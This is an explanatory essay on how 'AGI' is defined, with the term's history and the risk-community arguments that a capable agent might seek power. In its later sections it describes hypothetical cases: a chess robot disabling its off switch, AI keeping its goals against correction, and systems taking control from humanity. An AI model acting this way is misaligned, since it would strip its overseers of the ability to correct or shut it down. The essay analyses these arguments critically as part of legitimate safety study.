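# Three Meanings of AGI: Human-Level on Most Tasks, Superhuman on All Tasks, and the Catastrophic Agent

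## The three meanings of AGI and how they differ

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, refers to AI that can handle the broad range of tasks that people handle. Researchers adopted the term in the early 2000s to distinguish such AI from narrow AI, programs that each do one thing, such as filtering spam, spotting credit card fraud or playing chess. Several companies now say they aim to build AGI, and forecasters publish dates for its arrival, but no definition is generally accepted. In September 2026 OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, announced that AGI might have arrived or be close with its new model Astra. Musser, in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* (2026), pointed out that by some older definitions AGI had arrived several years earlier, and that by others AI systems still lack essential faculties.

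People who discuss catastrophic risk from AI use "AGI" to mean at least three things: a system about as good as people at most tasks, a system better than every human at every task, and an agent with its own aims that could take control from humanity. Someone who mistakes one meaning for another will misjudge how soon the system might arrive and what dangers it might pose.

### One word, three definitions

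Under the human-level meaning, an AGI is a system that matches people at most tasks, usually cognitive ones. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) use this meaning in *From AGI to ASI*, where AGI means "median human-level on most 'cognitive' tasks". They expect the first such system to be superhuman at many things already, since current models are far ahead of people in some respects and still not general enough in others.

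Under the superhuman meaning, an AGI outperforms every human at every task, or nearly every one. In Keep the Future Human's *What are AGI and superintelligence?*, the physicist Anthony Aguirre sets a similar bar, reserving "full" AGI for a system that can do "essentially all human cognitive tasks at or above top human expert level". He notes that no single person comes near this. A large group of the best experts would have this level of ability between them.

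Superintelligence is AI far more capable than the best humans in practically every field. It differs from the superhuman meaning of AGI in the size of its lead over humans. *Do we already have AGI?* (Todd, 2026) sets out the terms used by the forecasting group AI Futures, which has one name for a system at least as good as top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The group reserves "superintelligence" for a system whose lead over the best humans is twice the best humans' lead over the median professional. Writers call the transition from roughly human-level AI to superintelligence the takeoff, and they disagree about whether it would take months or decades. In ordinary talk, people often blur the distinction between AGI and superintelligence. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, told Musser that many people who now say AGI mean superintelligence.

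The dangerous-agent meaning of AGI concerns aims as well as ability. It refers to an autonomous agent with its own goals and enough power to take control from humanity. In this literature, an agent is a system that pursues objectives by planning with some model of the world. The most careful definition is in Carlsmith (2021), *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, which uses the label "APS" (advanced, planning and strategically aware). APS systems outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring power, such as political strategy, engineering or persuasion. They "make and execute plans, in pursuit of objectives", and they model fairly accurately what gaining power over people would allow. A system could have all these properties and still be obedient. The danger comes from misalignment, which means that a system pursues aims its makers and users did not intend.

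Others in the risk community (the researchers, writers and organisations whose main concern is catastrophe from advanced AI) simply call such an agent AGI. The term's history gives this usage some support. Definitions collected in 2026 by Helen Toner, a policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, include an early one by Cassio Pennachin and Ben Goertzel, who described a program that solves varied problems, "controls itself autonomously", and has its own worries and dispositions.

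### What a capability definition has to settle

The human-level and superhuman meanings both define AGI by what a system can do. Anyone writing such a definition has to make several choices, which often go unstated.

Definitions of human-level AGI differ in which humans they use as the standard. "Levels of AGI", a framework that Google DeepMind researchers published in 2023, uses skilled adults. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025) lists the framework's thresholds: "Competent" AGI reaches the 50th percentile of skilled adults across most tasks, "Expert" the 90th and "Virtuoso" the 99th, while "Superhuman" AGI outperforms everyone. Genewein and colleagues equate their definition of AGI with the "Competent" level, but they refer to the median human rather than the median skilled adult. A third Google DeepMind group, Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, propose in *Measuring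 Progress Toward AGI* (2026) comparing systems with a representative sample of adults who have finished secondary school.

These standards differ greatly for specialised work. The median adult speaks neither Finnish nor Korean, so a system could beat that adult with a very bad Finnish-to-Korean translation and still be far worse than the median translator, who is fluent in both. Todd prefers the specialist standard because employers do not fill jobs with people picked at random.

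*The Relativity of AGI* (2026) makes a more radical objection, that "human-level" has no fixed reference point because people differ in education, culture and access to tools. Genewein and colleagues raise a similar problem, that better tools make people more capable and so keep raising the bar. In the extreme case, humans could match a superintelligence at anything by first building one. Their test for superintelligence therefore fixes the comparison group and its technology. The system must reliably outdo tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who work on one problem for ten years with the technology of 2010. At the human level, Burnell and colleagues address the problem by giving people and machines the same instructions and tools, then reporting the percentage of people the machine outperforms. The objection is fair when "human-level" is used without further detail, but it is much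 weaker once the sample of people and their tools are specified.

Definitions of AGI also differ in which tasks they count. Under OpenAI's charter, AGI means highly autonomous systems that do better than people at "most economically valuable work". *How close are we to AI that surpasses human intelligence?* (Baum and Villasenor, 2023) compares this definition with the most common American jobs on the hiring site Indeed. The top ten included cashier, janitor, construction worker and bartender, and most of them require physical as well as mental work. If those jobs count, AGI will require good robots. Togelius (2025), by contrast, takes the economic definition to exclude physical manipulation and any activity that no one has found a way to charge for. Paid work and cognitive work only partly overlap, since bricklaying is paid but largely manual, and planning a family's week is cognitive but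 usually unpaid.

The share of tasks matters as much as the list. "Most" could mean 51 in 100 or 95 in 100, and a system that does 90 might fail at the same kind of task every time. For that reason, Burnell and colleagues score ten mental faculties separately and count a score below the human median on any of them as a significant weakness. The share also changes the timeline, which is a forecast, usually a probability distribution, of when AI will reach a stated milestone. In an interview reported in The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of “minimal AGI” by 2028*, Legg said that "minimal" AGI, which can do the cognitive tasks that most people typically do, is as likely as not by 2028. He expects "full" AGI, which covers the whole range of human thought, including new scientific theories and symphonies, three to six years later. Ajeya Cotra, a forecaster of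 AI progress, writes in her newsletter Planned Obsolescence that for people who expect powerful AI within a few years, changing the definition can easily double or triple the median forecast.

Definitions of AGI often leave out cost. *Artificial Adaptive Intelligence* (2026) criticizes definitions based on breadth of tasks in general for counting outputs while ignoring what they cost. A system that did an accountant's work at a hundred times an accountant's pay would match humans on a test but would not replace any accountants. Todd therefore includes "for the same or lower cost as a skilled human" in one of the milestones he would use in place of AGI. How much this requirement delays the milestone depends on how fast prices fall. Genewein and colleagues estimate, conservatively, that the computing cost of a fixed AI workload drops by a factor of four each year. At that rate, the hundredfold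 gap would close in a little over three years.

The last difference is how much the system must do without supervision. OpenAI's charter includes autonomy in its definition, but the company's *Our vision for the future of AGI* leaves it out, describing AGI as "AI systems that are generally smarter than humans." *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) explains that "Levels of AGI" grades autonomy on a separate scale, so a system can reach a high level while a person directs every step. METR, which tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, includes autonomy indirectly, through the length of the work. Its *AGI: Definitions and Potential Impacts* (2025) reserves the term for AI that automates the vast majority of non-physical work at expert level, including projects that last months.

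Autonomy of this sort is different from having goals of one's own. A building contractor may work for months without supervision and build exactly the house the client ordered. Burnell and colleagues make the same distinction when they set aside a system's propensities, "what it will tend to do", as separate from its abilities. A definition can specify the humans, the tasks, the share, the cost and the autonomy and still leave open what the system is trying to do.

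### Three systems and 100 tasks

A hypothetical example helps show how the meanings relate. Three AI systems face the same 100 manual and mental tasks, and "most" means at least 80 of them. System A matches professionals at 85 tasks and acts only on request. System B is strong at 60, including planning, hacking and persuasion. It is so much better than the best humans at those three that it could take control from humans, and it pursues a lasting goal that nobody intended. System C outperforms everyone at all 100 tasks and has no goals of its own.

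| System (invented) | Human-level meaning | Superhuman meaning | Dangerous-agent meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: 85 tasks at professional level, acts on request | Yes | No | No |
| B: strong at 60 tasks, pursues a lasting goal | No | No | Yes |
| C: best at all 100 tasks, no goals of its own | Yes | Yes | No |

System C shows that the superhuman meaning implies the human-level one, because a system that beats everyone at every task also matches ordinary people at most tasks. This holds only if both definitions use the same tasks and the same terms. A system that outdid every expert at cognitive work but could not do physical work would be a full AGI by Aguirre's definition, but would fall short of OpenAI's charter as Baum and Villasenor read it.

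System B shows that an AI can be a dangerous agent without meeting either of the other two definitions of AGI. This does not depend on setting the cutoff at 80. With a cutoff of 51, System B would also count as human-level, but removing 20 of the skills that don't make it dangerous would put it below the cutoff again and leave it just as dangerous. Carlsmith's definition allows for this, since it requires systems to outperform the best humans only on "some set of tasks". The reference site AISafety.info also notes that an AI could become uncontrollable through hacking skill alone, without being an AGI or a superintelligence.

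The dangerous-agent meaning requires only that humans lose control to an AI system, not that they go extinct. In a January 2026 post in Planned Obsolescence, Cotra observes that AI systems that killed every human would also stop functioning themselves, unless they could already run the power plants, chip factories and robots they depend on. Running all of these would take an enormous range of abilities. But she also finds it plausible that AI could take over and stay in control while people still did key physical jobs for it, perhaps under coercion. Causing extinction therefore requires a much broader system than taking control does.

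The other two systems show that ability does not imply danger of this kind. System A works well and waits for instructions. Some readers will doubt that System C could exist, because if one of the 100 tasks is to run a company for a year, whatever does it best must plan, adapt and persist. Carlsmith takes this seriously, and discusses planning both as something developers will want because it is useful and as a possible by-product of sophistication. This is a reason to think systems like C might be rare or hard to build, but they are not contradictory. A system can plan towards an end that a user has set, and stop when the user says so, without having a lasting end of its own. System C could also do terrible harm on a tyrant's orders, but then the tyrant would be the one taking control.

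Getting from either capability meaning to catastrophe therefore requires further premises, and Carlsmith gives one set. Developers must have strong incentives to build systems that plan and understand power. Systems that would never seek power in unintended ways must be much harder to build than systems that would, but that still look attractive enough to deploy. Some deployed systems must then seek power, their efforts must together permanently disempower nearly everyone, and that outcome must amount to an existential catastrophe. Each of these premises can be false however capable the system is. Cotra writes that AI which had outgrown any need for human help could trivially take over the world "if they wanted to", a condition that covers most of Carlsmith's premises. A general argument that very capable systems would want to take over developed between 2000 and 2014, and much of the risk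 community's use of "AGI" depends on it. *Sapience, understanding, and "AGI"*, an essay from within that community, attributes much of the confusion in debates about existential risk to the failure to treat agency explicitly.

The three meanings of AGI are easy to tell apart on paper, so it is odd that they shared a name for so long. Toner attributes this to how distant AGI was. While every real system was narrow, the term indicated a general direction, and nobody needed to define the endpoint exactly. If ability had risen smoothly, from mouse to chimpanzee to human, one system might have met all three definitions at about the same time. Instead, progress has been jagged, with machines far above people at some tasks and below them at others. Distance explains well why the human-level and superhuman meanings blurred together, since they are two points on one scale. It explains the agent meaning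 less well, because a smooth rise in ability would not by itself give a machine aims. This leaves open why the people most worried about catastrophe came to use one word for a competent worker, a mind better than anyone's and an adversary.

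## 1965–2007: from the ultraintelligent machine to the name AGI

The superhuman meaning of AGI is more than thirty years older than the term. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, the statistician I. J. Good (1965) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that "can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". This definition covers intellectual work but not manual work. Because it requires the machine to "far" surpass humans, it goes beyond the superhuman meaning and describes what people now call superintelligence.

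Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so an ultraintelligent machine would design better machines than people can. Those machines would be even better designers, so Good expected an "intelligence explosion" that would leave human intelligence far behind.

By Good's definition, the machine would be better than people at designing machines. An intelligence explosion follows only if we also assume that the improvements don't shrink too quickly. If the first redesign added ten points of ability on some scale, and each later one added half as much as the one before, the total gain would never exceed twenty points. The argument also relies only on the machine's ability to design AI. A program that was superb at that but hopeless at law or poetry could start the same process, so an intelligence explosion would not require a machine that met Good's definition.

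Good thought it more probable than not that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine in the twentieth century, according to organism.earth's *All quotes from Irving John Good's*. In 1976 he wrote that a chess program of grandmaster strength would bring people "within an ace of" one. *What is AGI?* (2013), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an organisation in the risk community, quotes this remark as a lesson in humility. IBM's chess computer Deep Blue beat the world champion in 1997 but could only play chess. Good had taken one difficult skill as a sign that the others would soon follow.

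In his best-known line, Good wrote that the first ultraintelligent machine is the last invention people need ever make, provided that it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Gizmodo reports this condition, which the quotation on organism.earth leaves out. Good therefore treated control as separate from ability, so a machine could be ultraintelligent by his definition without being docile. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky and the philosopher Nick Bostrom later made that possibility central to what the risk community meant by AGI.

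### Gubrud's definition

The earliest known use of "artificial general intelligence" is in Mark Gubrud's 1997 paper on war, *Nanotechnology and International Security*. Gubrud was mainly concerned with machines that could build weapons molecule by molecule and copy themselves, but he thought advanced AI could cause much the same trouble without such machines. He defined advanced artificial general intelligence as systems that "rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed", can reason with general knowledge, and can take over wherever industry or the military would otherwise need a human mind. His examples include running a mine, flying an aeroplane and planning a battle. The systems did not have to be conscious or resemble a brain.

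"Rival or surpass" covers both the human-level and the superhuman meaning, and Gubrud gave a reason for not separating them: "Merely to reproduce human intelligence is thus probably to surpass human capability." A machine that reasoned as well as a person would not get tired, would have direct access to databases and fast calculation, and could be copied without twenty years of schooling. These are good reasons to expect a human-level machine to produce more work than a human, but weaker reasons to expect the work to be better. A million copies of an average translator could translate more text than any person, but none would translate a poem as well as the best translator.

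The danger Gubrud described came from machines that obey people. Human soldiers and workers limit the pace of an arms race because they get tired, make mistakes and resist "being herded into senseless wars". A fully automated military could be ordered into action without these limits, and rival states would feel pressure to arm quickly and strike first. Gubrud knew of the argument that machines would inevitably escape human control, but he found it more frightening that such a technology might be "committed to warfare and divided against itself". The term "AGI" therefore appeared alongside a catastrophe from the beginning, but Gubrud's catastrophe did not require the machines to have goals of their own.

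### Legg's suggestion and Goertzel's book

The term spread from a later proposal, not from Gubrud's paper. Around 2002 the AI researchers Ben Goertzel and Cassio Pennachin were editing a collection on ambitious AI projects and needed a title. In *Who coined the term “AGI”?*, Goertzel recalls that the working title was "Real AI", which he knew was too controversial. He told Muehlhauser (2013) in *Ben Goertzel on AGI as a Field* that "narrow AI is also real AI in its own sense". The futurist Ray Kurzweil used "strong AI", but that implied that existing systems were weak, even though Deep Blue was strong at chess. Philosophers also used the term for a claim about whether machines can have minds. Goertzel emailed friends for ideas, and Shane Legg, who had worked for him and later co-founded DeepMind, proposed "artificial general intelligence". Goertzel thought it lacked pizazz but found nothing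 better. He learned of Gubrud's paper some years later.

The term became a book title with *Artificial General Intelligence* (Goertzel and Pennachin, 2006), a hardback that appeared in November 2006 with a copyright date of 2007. In the opening chapter, *Contemporary Approaches to Artificial General Intelligence*, Pennachin and Goertzel contrast AGI with "narrow AI", a phrase that Goertzel (2007) believed he had picked up from Kurzweil. They grant that some narrow programs are extremely successful, though such programs lacked range.

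"General" therefore set no level of skill. A small child is more general than Deep Blue but much worse at chess. MIRI makes the distinction with an imaginary "Kludge AI", a bundle of the best narrow programs, which would be superhuman at a few tasks and terrible at most. MIRI admits that a person's abilities are uneven too. But a person can apply what they learn in one area to another and cope with unfamiliar problems, which the bundle might not be able to do. Goertzel also insisted that no real system would ever be totally general, and he later proposed a formal measure of generality separate from the degree of intelligence. When he and eleven other researchers wanted to specify a level, they added it to the name. *Mapping the Landscape of Human-Level Artificial General Intelligence* (Adams, Arel and colleagues, 2012) aimed at "the broad range of general intelligence found in humans".

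The loose term suited Goertzel, who wanted money and collaborators for his own projects and a research community open to every approach. At a 2006 workshop in Bethesda, he found that many AI researchers had such ambitions but kept quiet about them to protect their reputations. A strict definition would probably have excluded some of them.

Some early descriptions of AGI included more than the ability to do many kinds of tasks. The library catalogue entry for *Artificial general intelligence* (2007) refers to "autonomous, self-reflective, self-improving, commonsensical intelligence", which is similar to the self-controlling program in Pennachin and Goertzel's own definition. These properties describe an agent, though not necessarily a dangerous one.

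### Nilsson's employment test

While the AGI book was in preparation, Nils Nilsson, one of the founders of AI research, made the human-level meaning measurable. His 2005 article, *Human-Level Artificial Intelligence? Be Serious!*, proposed an "employment test" to replace the Turing test, which a machine passes if judges cannot tell it from a person in conversation. Under Nilsson's test, as quoted in Foresight Institute's *robo habilis*, AI programs must be able to do the jobs that people ordinarily do, and the fraction of jobs they can do acceptably measures progress towards human-level AI.

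Nilsson listed 22 jobs as a sample, including computer programmer, paralegal, dishwasher, roofer's helper, geographer, and marriage and family counsellor. The full list had more than 1,500, he told students at Stanford in *Human-Level Artificial Intelligence & Cognitive Science* (Nilsson, 2008). He expected colleagues to object that nobody would ever automate all of those jobs, and his answer was, "Just what do you think human-level AI means?" He changed the test to require only that machines be able to do the work, not that employers replace anyone, partly because many current jobs would disappear anyway, as the making of buggy whips had.

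The percentage of jobs machines could do was an advance on a vague comparison with "humans", but it measures automation better than it measures generality. A thousand narrow programs, each built for one job, could raise the score as much as one versatile system could. Nilsson, who recognised this difference, argued against building special-purpose systems and for building "general-purpose, educable systems" that could learn any of thousands of jobs, a goal that Adams and colleagues adopted. But this was advice to researchers, and the percentage does not show whether they followed it.

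Nilsson's test also makes "human-level" more demanding than it sounds. MIRI, which leaned towards the test as its working definition of AGI, suggested giving machines a vocational exam for each economically important job, and doubted that any one human could pass a long list of them. A machine that passed them all would be no better than an ordinary worker at each job, but it could do more jobs than any living person. This is one way the human-level meaning overlaps with the superhuman one, and OpenAI's later definition of AGI by paid work has the same ambiguity.

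### Legg and Hutter's universal intelligence

Two years after Nilsson's article, Legg and the computer scientist Marcus Hutter tried to measure intelligence without using humans as the standard. *Universal Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) informally defines intelligence as how well an agent can achieve its goals across many different environments, then expresses each part of that definition mathematically.

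An agent and an environment take turns. The agent acts, and the environment returns an observation and a reward, which is a number showing how well things are going. In one of their examples, the agent guesses how many heads will come up on two coins and wins a dollar if it is right. With fair coins, the best policy is to guess one head every time, which wins half the time. If the coins are biased, a good agent notices and changes its guess. Almost any game, exam or practical problem fits this format. The score adds up the agent's results across all of them:

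Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over every environment μ in E

- π (pi) is the agent, a rule that chooses the next action from everything that has happened so far. The choice can involve chance.
- μ (mu) is one environment, which fixes the probability of each observation and reward, given what has happened so far.
- E is the set of all environments that a computer program can describe and whose total reward never exceeds 1.
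- V(π, μ) is the total reward that agent π can expect in environment μ, so it lies between 0 and 1.
- K(μ) is the complexity of the environment: the length, in bits, of the shortest program that describes it on some fixed computer, called the reference machine.
- 2^(−K(μ)) is the weight of the environment. Each extra bit of complexity halves it.
- Υ (upsilon) is the agent's universal intelligence.

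A toy example with two agents and three environments shows how the weights work, using complexities far smaller than real ones would be. The specialist is a perfect chess program that is nearly useless elsewhere, and the generalist is a simple learner that always loses at chess.

| Environment (invented) | Complexity K | Weight | Specialist's expected reward | Generalist's expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
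| Reward for pressing one particular button | 2 bits | 1/4 | 0.1 | 0.8 |
| Reward for alternating between two buttons | 3 bits | 1/8 | 0.1 | 0.6 |
| Chess | 6 bits | 1/64 | 1.0 | 0.0 |

The specialist scores 0.1 × 1/4 + 0.1 × 1/8 + 1.0 × 1/64, or about 0.053. The generalist scores 0.8 × 1/4 + 0.6 × 1/8 + 0.0 × 1/64, or 0.275, about five times as much. Legg and Hutter likewise rank Deep Blue below a basic program that keeps a table of which actions have worked well. This is the contrast between general and narrow in mathematical form, and being general in this sense implies little about skill. If the generalist became a perfect chess player, its score would rise by only 1/64.

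Legg and Hutter justify the weights by Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the data. People continue the series 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10, although a more complicated formula fits the same four numbers and gives 58. Giving simple environments more weight rewards agents that generally reason this way. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports linking intelligence to good decisions across many environments but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor. The objection matters because the weights determine how agents rank. An environment with a long description hardly affects the score, and nobody has shown that the problems people care about, such as running a hospital, have short descriptions.

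The ranking also depends on the choice of reference machine. On a computer with the rules of chess built in, the chess environment might take 1 bit to describe and the two button games 5 and 6 bits. The specialist would then score about 0.505 and the generalist about 0.034, which reverses their order. Legg and Hutter acknowledge that rankings can change this way, but expect the effect to be minor for highly intelligent machines and simple reference machines. They concede that nobody has found an elegant solution.

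No one can calculate the exact score either. Finding K requires showing that no shorter program produces the same description. No general method can show this, because some shorter programs may run for ever, and there is no general way to tell whether a program that is still running will eventually produce the description. Legg and Hutter reply that a definition does not have to be a test. Mathematicians define a random sequence as one with no pattern, although they can check only for some patterns. A practical test could draw environments at random and weight the results, and Legg and Veness tried to build one in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011).

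The measure is a continuous scale that has a maximum but does not mark human level. The highest possible score belongs to AIXI, a theoretical agent of Hutter's that no computer could run. The measure ignores the resources an agent uses. Legg and Hutter argued that if a rat could learn and solve problems as well as a person, nobody would call it more intelligent because its brain was smaller. They did not know where people would score. They thought people would do well in very simple environments, but much of the brain is specialised for information from human senses, and they wondered whether some learning algorithms might not be far behind. Until someone measures people on this scale, no score on it corresponds to the human-level or the superhuman meaning.

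Legg and Hutter's formula treats every intelligent system as an agent pursuing reward. This does not bring it closer to the dangerous-agent meaning, because the environment supplies the reward and so sets the task. A high score shows that an agent can achieve many different goals if they bring reward, but not what it would pursue otherwise. Legg and Hutter judge only behaviour, not what goes on inside the agent. An agent that simply takes on whatever task it meets would get the same score as one that earned the same rewards while waiting for a chance to pursue a lasting aim of its own.

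## 2000–2014: how AGI came to stand for a dangerous agent

Legg and Hutter's formula scores agents on goals that the environment sets for them. The first people to work full-time on the dangers of advanced AI worried instead about what a very capable system would pursue on its own. Many of them worked at or with the Singularity Institute, which Yudkowsky co-founded in 2000 and which became MIRI in 2013. They borrowed the word AGI from Goertzel's circle, kept his emphasis on generality, and argued that a general system would, by default, become an agent that people could not control.

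### How the risk writers took up the word

Yudkowsky (2001), in *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, used the term "AI" because Legg had not yet proposed "AGI". He wrote about systems that had "advanced to the point of making real-world plans in pursuit of goals", a threshold that concerns agency and sets no particular level of skill. He called such a system "Friendly" if it would benefit people without harming them.

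A year later, in *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence* (2002), a chapter for Goertzel and Pennachin's book, Yudkowsky described human intelligence as the ability to start from a desired outcome and reason backward to the actions that would bring it about. By 2008 he routinely used "AGI" for the thing he feared. In *Above-Average AI Scientists* (2008), he complained that people at AGI conferences were "ordinary" and rushed to write code without a theory that would keep a self-improving system stable. He wrote that in a sensible world the whole study of AGI would start from "the one overwhelming fact of the indescribably huge effects". Under Goertzel's definition, someone could build an AGI simply because it was interesting software, but Yudkowsky thought that anyone who saw it that way had failed to grasp the project.

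Bostrom and Yudkowsky endorsed the term "AGI" in *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, which jasmi.news' history of the term, *agi (disambiguation)*, dates to 2011. They called it "the emerging term of art used to denote 'real' AI", cited Goertzel and Pennachin's book, and named generality as the trait that existing AI lacked.

Up to this point, Bostrom and Yudkowsky use Goertzel's meaning, but they then turn to safety. They contrast a toaster, whose designer can foresee most of what will happen inside it, with Deep Blue, whose programmers could not predict its moves but had good reason to expect them to lead towards a win. They argue that no list of permitted behaviours can make a general system safe, because it will meet situations that nobody foresaw. Its engineers must instead check "what the system is trying to do". The paper now describes the general intelligence as having "preferences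 over distant consequences", which its account of generality did not mention. It adds them because a system can avoid unforeseen harms only if it predicts the results of its actions and chooses accordingly. That is a reason why a *safe* general system would need such preferences, but it doesn't show that every general system will have them.

Formal definitions in the risk community often stayed with ability. AI Impacts' *Glossary of AI Risk Terminology and common AI terms* defines AGI as skill at intellectual tasks across at least the human range, with no mention of goals. The danger became attached to the word through an argument, which has five premises:

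1. A generally intelligent system will be an agent that pursues goals.
2. Almost any goal can go with high intelligence.
3. Most goals make it useful to survive, acquire resources and resist changes to one's goals.
4. Human values are a small target, so the system's goals will probably conflict with them.
5. The system will outgrow its makers quickly, before they can correct it.

In *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2010), Yudkowsky, Shulman and colleagues argued that a powerful system indifferent to people might divert the energy and materials people need to live. They dismissed the idea of a robot rebellion driven by resentment.

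### General systems as agents with goals

The computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued for the first premise to AGI researchers at their first conference, in Memphis in March 2008. Omohundro (2009), in *AGI-08 Talk*, defined an intelligent system as one "attempting to accomplish some goal by taking actions in the world". He applied his conclusions to all the systems discussed there, but his definition could not show that those systems fit it. Yudkowsky had offered a better argument in 2001. He argued that a mind that always chose the first option in alphabetical order would take actions that cancelled each other out. To get coherent results, a mind must compare the likely outcomes of its actions with the outcome it is aiming for.

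Omohundro also imagined someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis. If this person will pay $10 for each move to a preferred city, they can spend $30 on three moves and end up back where they started. Omohundro relied on a theorem from economics that an agent safe from all such losses must act as if it were maximising expected utility. A utility function gives each possible outcome a number for how desirable it is, and expected utility is the average of those numbers weighted by probability. Omohundro expected self-improving systems to look for flaws in themselves that would allow such losses, and to remove them.

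In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) accepted much of Omohundro's case but doubted this step. An agent that doesn't expect to meet anyone who will exploit its inconsistencies loses little by keeping them. The theorem also doesn't specify what the agent values. A utility function can rank carrying out the user's latest instruction highest, so an agent can maximise that function without having any lasting aim of its own.

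The roboticist Rodney Brooks objected that people who feared AI had confused progress in one aspect of it with "the enormity and complexity of building sentient volitional intelligence" (quoted in MIRI's *Brooks and Searle on AI volition and timelines*, 2015). Responsible Intelligent Systems' *The fantasies around "basic AI drives"* (2018) objects more specifically that a chess program's goals mean nothing outside its search space, because the program compares board positions and none of them represents the power cable.

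The risk writers answered the point about sentience by arguing that goal-oriented behaviour doesn't require awareness. Yudkowsky's basic example was a thermostat, which steers a room towards a temperature without being aware of anything. The point about the search space is harder to answer. Omohundro's argument applies to a system whose model of the world includes itself and its off switch, and ordinary chess programs have no such model. A system that could do most human jobs probably would have one, because many jobs require planning in the real world. This supports the claim that a general system will be *able* to pursue goals over long periods, but whether it will have lasting goals of its own depends on how people build it.

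### Any goal with any level of intelligence

Bostrom named the second premise the orthogonality thesis. It holds that a mind at almost any level of intelligence could, in principle, have "more or less any final goal". An agent pursues a final goal for its own sake and an instrumental goal as a means to something else. By intelligence, Bostrom meant skill at prediction, planning and fitting means to ends. He allowed a few exceptions, such as a very simple system that might have no room for complicated goals, or a mind that urgently wanted to be stupid and might not stay intelligent for long.

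The argument for the thesis is that planning works the same way whatever the goal. A program that finds the fastest route to a hospital works just as well for a driver on the way to rob a bank. Bostrom's examples were an agent that counts the grains of sand on a beach and one that calculates the digits of pi forever.

Philosophers who believe in objective moral truths can object that a sufficiently intelligent agent would discover those truths and be motivated to act well. Bostrom replied that the agent's other desires might override that motivation, or that it might become extremely intelligent without ever forming the relevant beliefs. He also borrowed the philosopher Derek Parfit's example of a man who cares about his pain on every day except future Tuesdays. The man would accept agony next Tuesday to avoid a mild ache on Wednesday, which may well be irrational, but he could still be an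 excellent planner.

This reply succeeds by defining "intelligence" narrowly, which also limits what the thesis can prove. The thesis describes which minds are possible, not how likely engineers are to build them. Bostrom pointed out that a goal may be possible for a superintelligence and still be very hard to install. In *Ethical issues in advanced artificial intelligence*, an essay dating from 2003, Bostrom (2006) had allowed that a superintelligence might surpass humans in moral thinking, but left its motives to its designers. The thesis rules out the assumption that a machine will be kind because it is clever, but it gives no reason to expect an unkind one.

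### Survival, resources and resistance to change

In *The Basic AI Drives*, the paper behind his Memphis talk, Omohundro (2007) argued that advanced systems would share certain "drives", tendencies "which will be present unless explicitly counteracted". He chose a chess robot as his example because it seems harmless. A robot whose only aim is to win chess games has a reason to stay on, because it can't win any when switched off. For the same reason, according to his website, Self-Aware Systems, it will resist anyone who tries to make it play checkers as well. More computers and energy would also help it win.

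In an example with invented numbers, a robot expects to win 1,000 games a year for the next ten years if it keeps running. There is a 50% chance that its owners will switch it off tomorrow. Disabling the switch would take as long as playing ten games.

- If the robot leaves the switch alone, it can expect 0.5 × 10,000 = 5,000 wins.
- If it disables the switch, it can expect 10,000 − 10 = 9,990 wins.

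Disabling the switch nearly doubles the robot's expected score, even though nobody programmed it to value its survival. This result depends on the robot having a goal that extends beyond the current game. If its goal covered only that game, and its owners always let it finish, disabling the switch would not raise its expected score.

Bostrom called his version the instrumental convergence thesis. He listed five widely useful means: self-preservation, unchanged final goals, greater intelligence, better technology, and more resources. He disliked the word "drive" because it suggests an urge. Most adults file tax returns because not filing would cause trouble that interferes with almost anything else they want, but nobody has a drive to do it. He also described exceptions, such as an agent that might deliberately change its own goals so that others could trust its promises.

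Giving the system a modest goal does not necessarily avoid the problem. Bostrom considered an agent whose goal is to make exactly 32 paperclips. Once it has made them, there is still a tiny chance that it has miscounted, so it can raise its expected utility by checking again, and then by acquiring more equipment to check with. It would keep doing this unless its utility function included a small penalty for each check.

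The most serious objection is that other reasons can outweigh a reason to seek power. Most people would find more money useful, but few rob banks. An agent among others of similar strength may do better by trading and keeping its word. Bostrom conceded much of this, writing that agents without easy ways of gathering resources may find the effort not worthwhile, and that powerful rivals complicate the reasoning in ways nobody fully understood. His confident predictions concern a superintelligence without serious rivals, which would lose almost nothing by taking more. Convergence therefore gives the strongest reasons for seizing resources to an agent that is already far ahead of everyone else, and the argument needs an account of how it got there.

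### Human values as a small target

If almost any goal is possible and most goals lead to conflict over resources, safety depends on which goals the system has. Yudkowsky and colleagues held that human values are extremely complicated and that people cannot see this complexity through introspection. A short instruction therefore leaves out most of what its author cares about. Bostrom added that it would probably be easier to build a superintelligence that only calculates digits of pi than one that values human welfare.

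If human values have 20 independent parts and designers have a 95% chance of capturing each one, their chance of capturing all 20 is 0.95^20, or about 36%. This invented calculation supports the premise only if a single omission is disastrous and nobody can repair it later. Omitting a taste for music, for example, would be a loss but might not be disastrous.

Yudkowsky himself had raised a more hopeful possibility in 2001, that designers might not need to spell out every value if an AI fully understood what people understand when they hear a story like the following. Sceptics might describe people asking an AI to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers. The AI turns the solar system into computing hardware and exterminates humanity along the way. The story frightens people because they know at once that this is not what was wanted. Yudkowsky and colleagues suggested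 designing an AI that learns human values by observing people and asking them questions.

Under the orthogonality thesis, however, an agent can understand a value without sharing it. A spy can know a country's laws perfectly and have no wish to obey them. Yudkowsky and colleagues also argued that an agent will tend to protect whatever goals it has, just as Gandhi would refuse a pill that he knew would make him want to kill people. An AI would keep its goals whether they were good or bad, so its makers would have to get them roughly right before it could prevent corrections.

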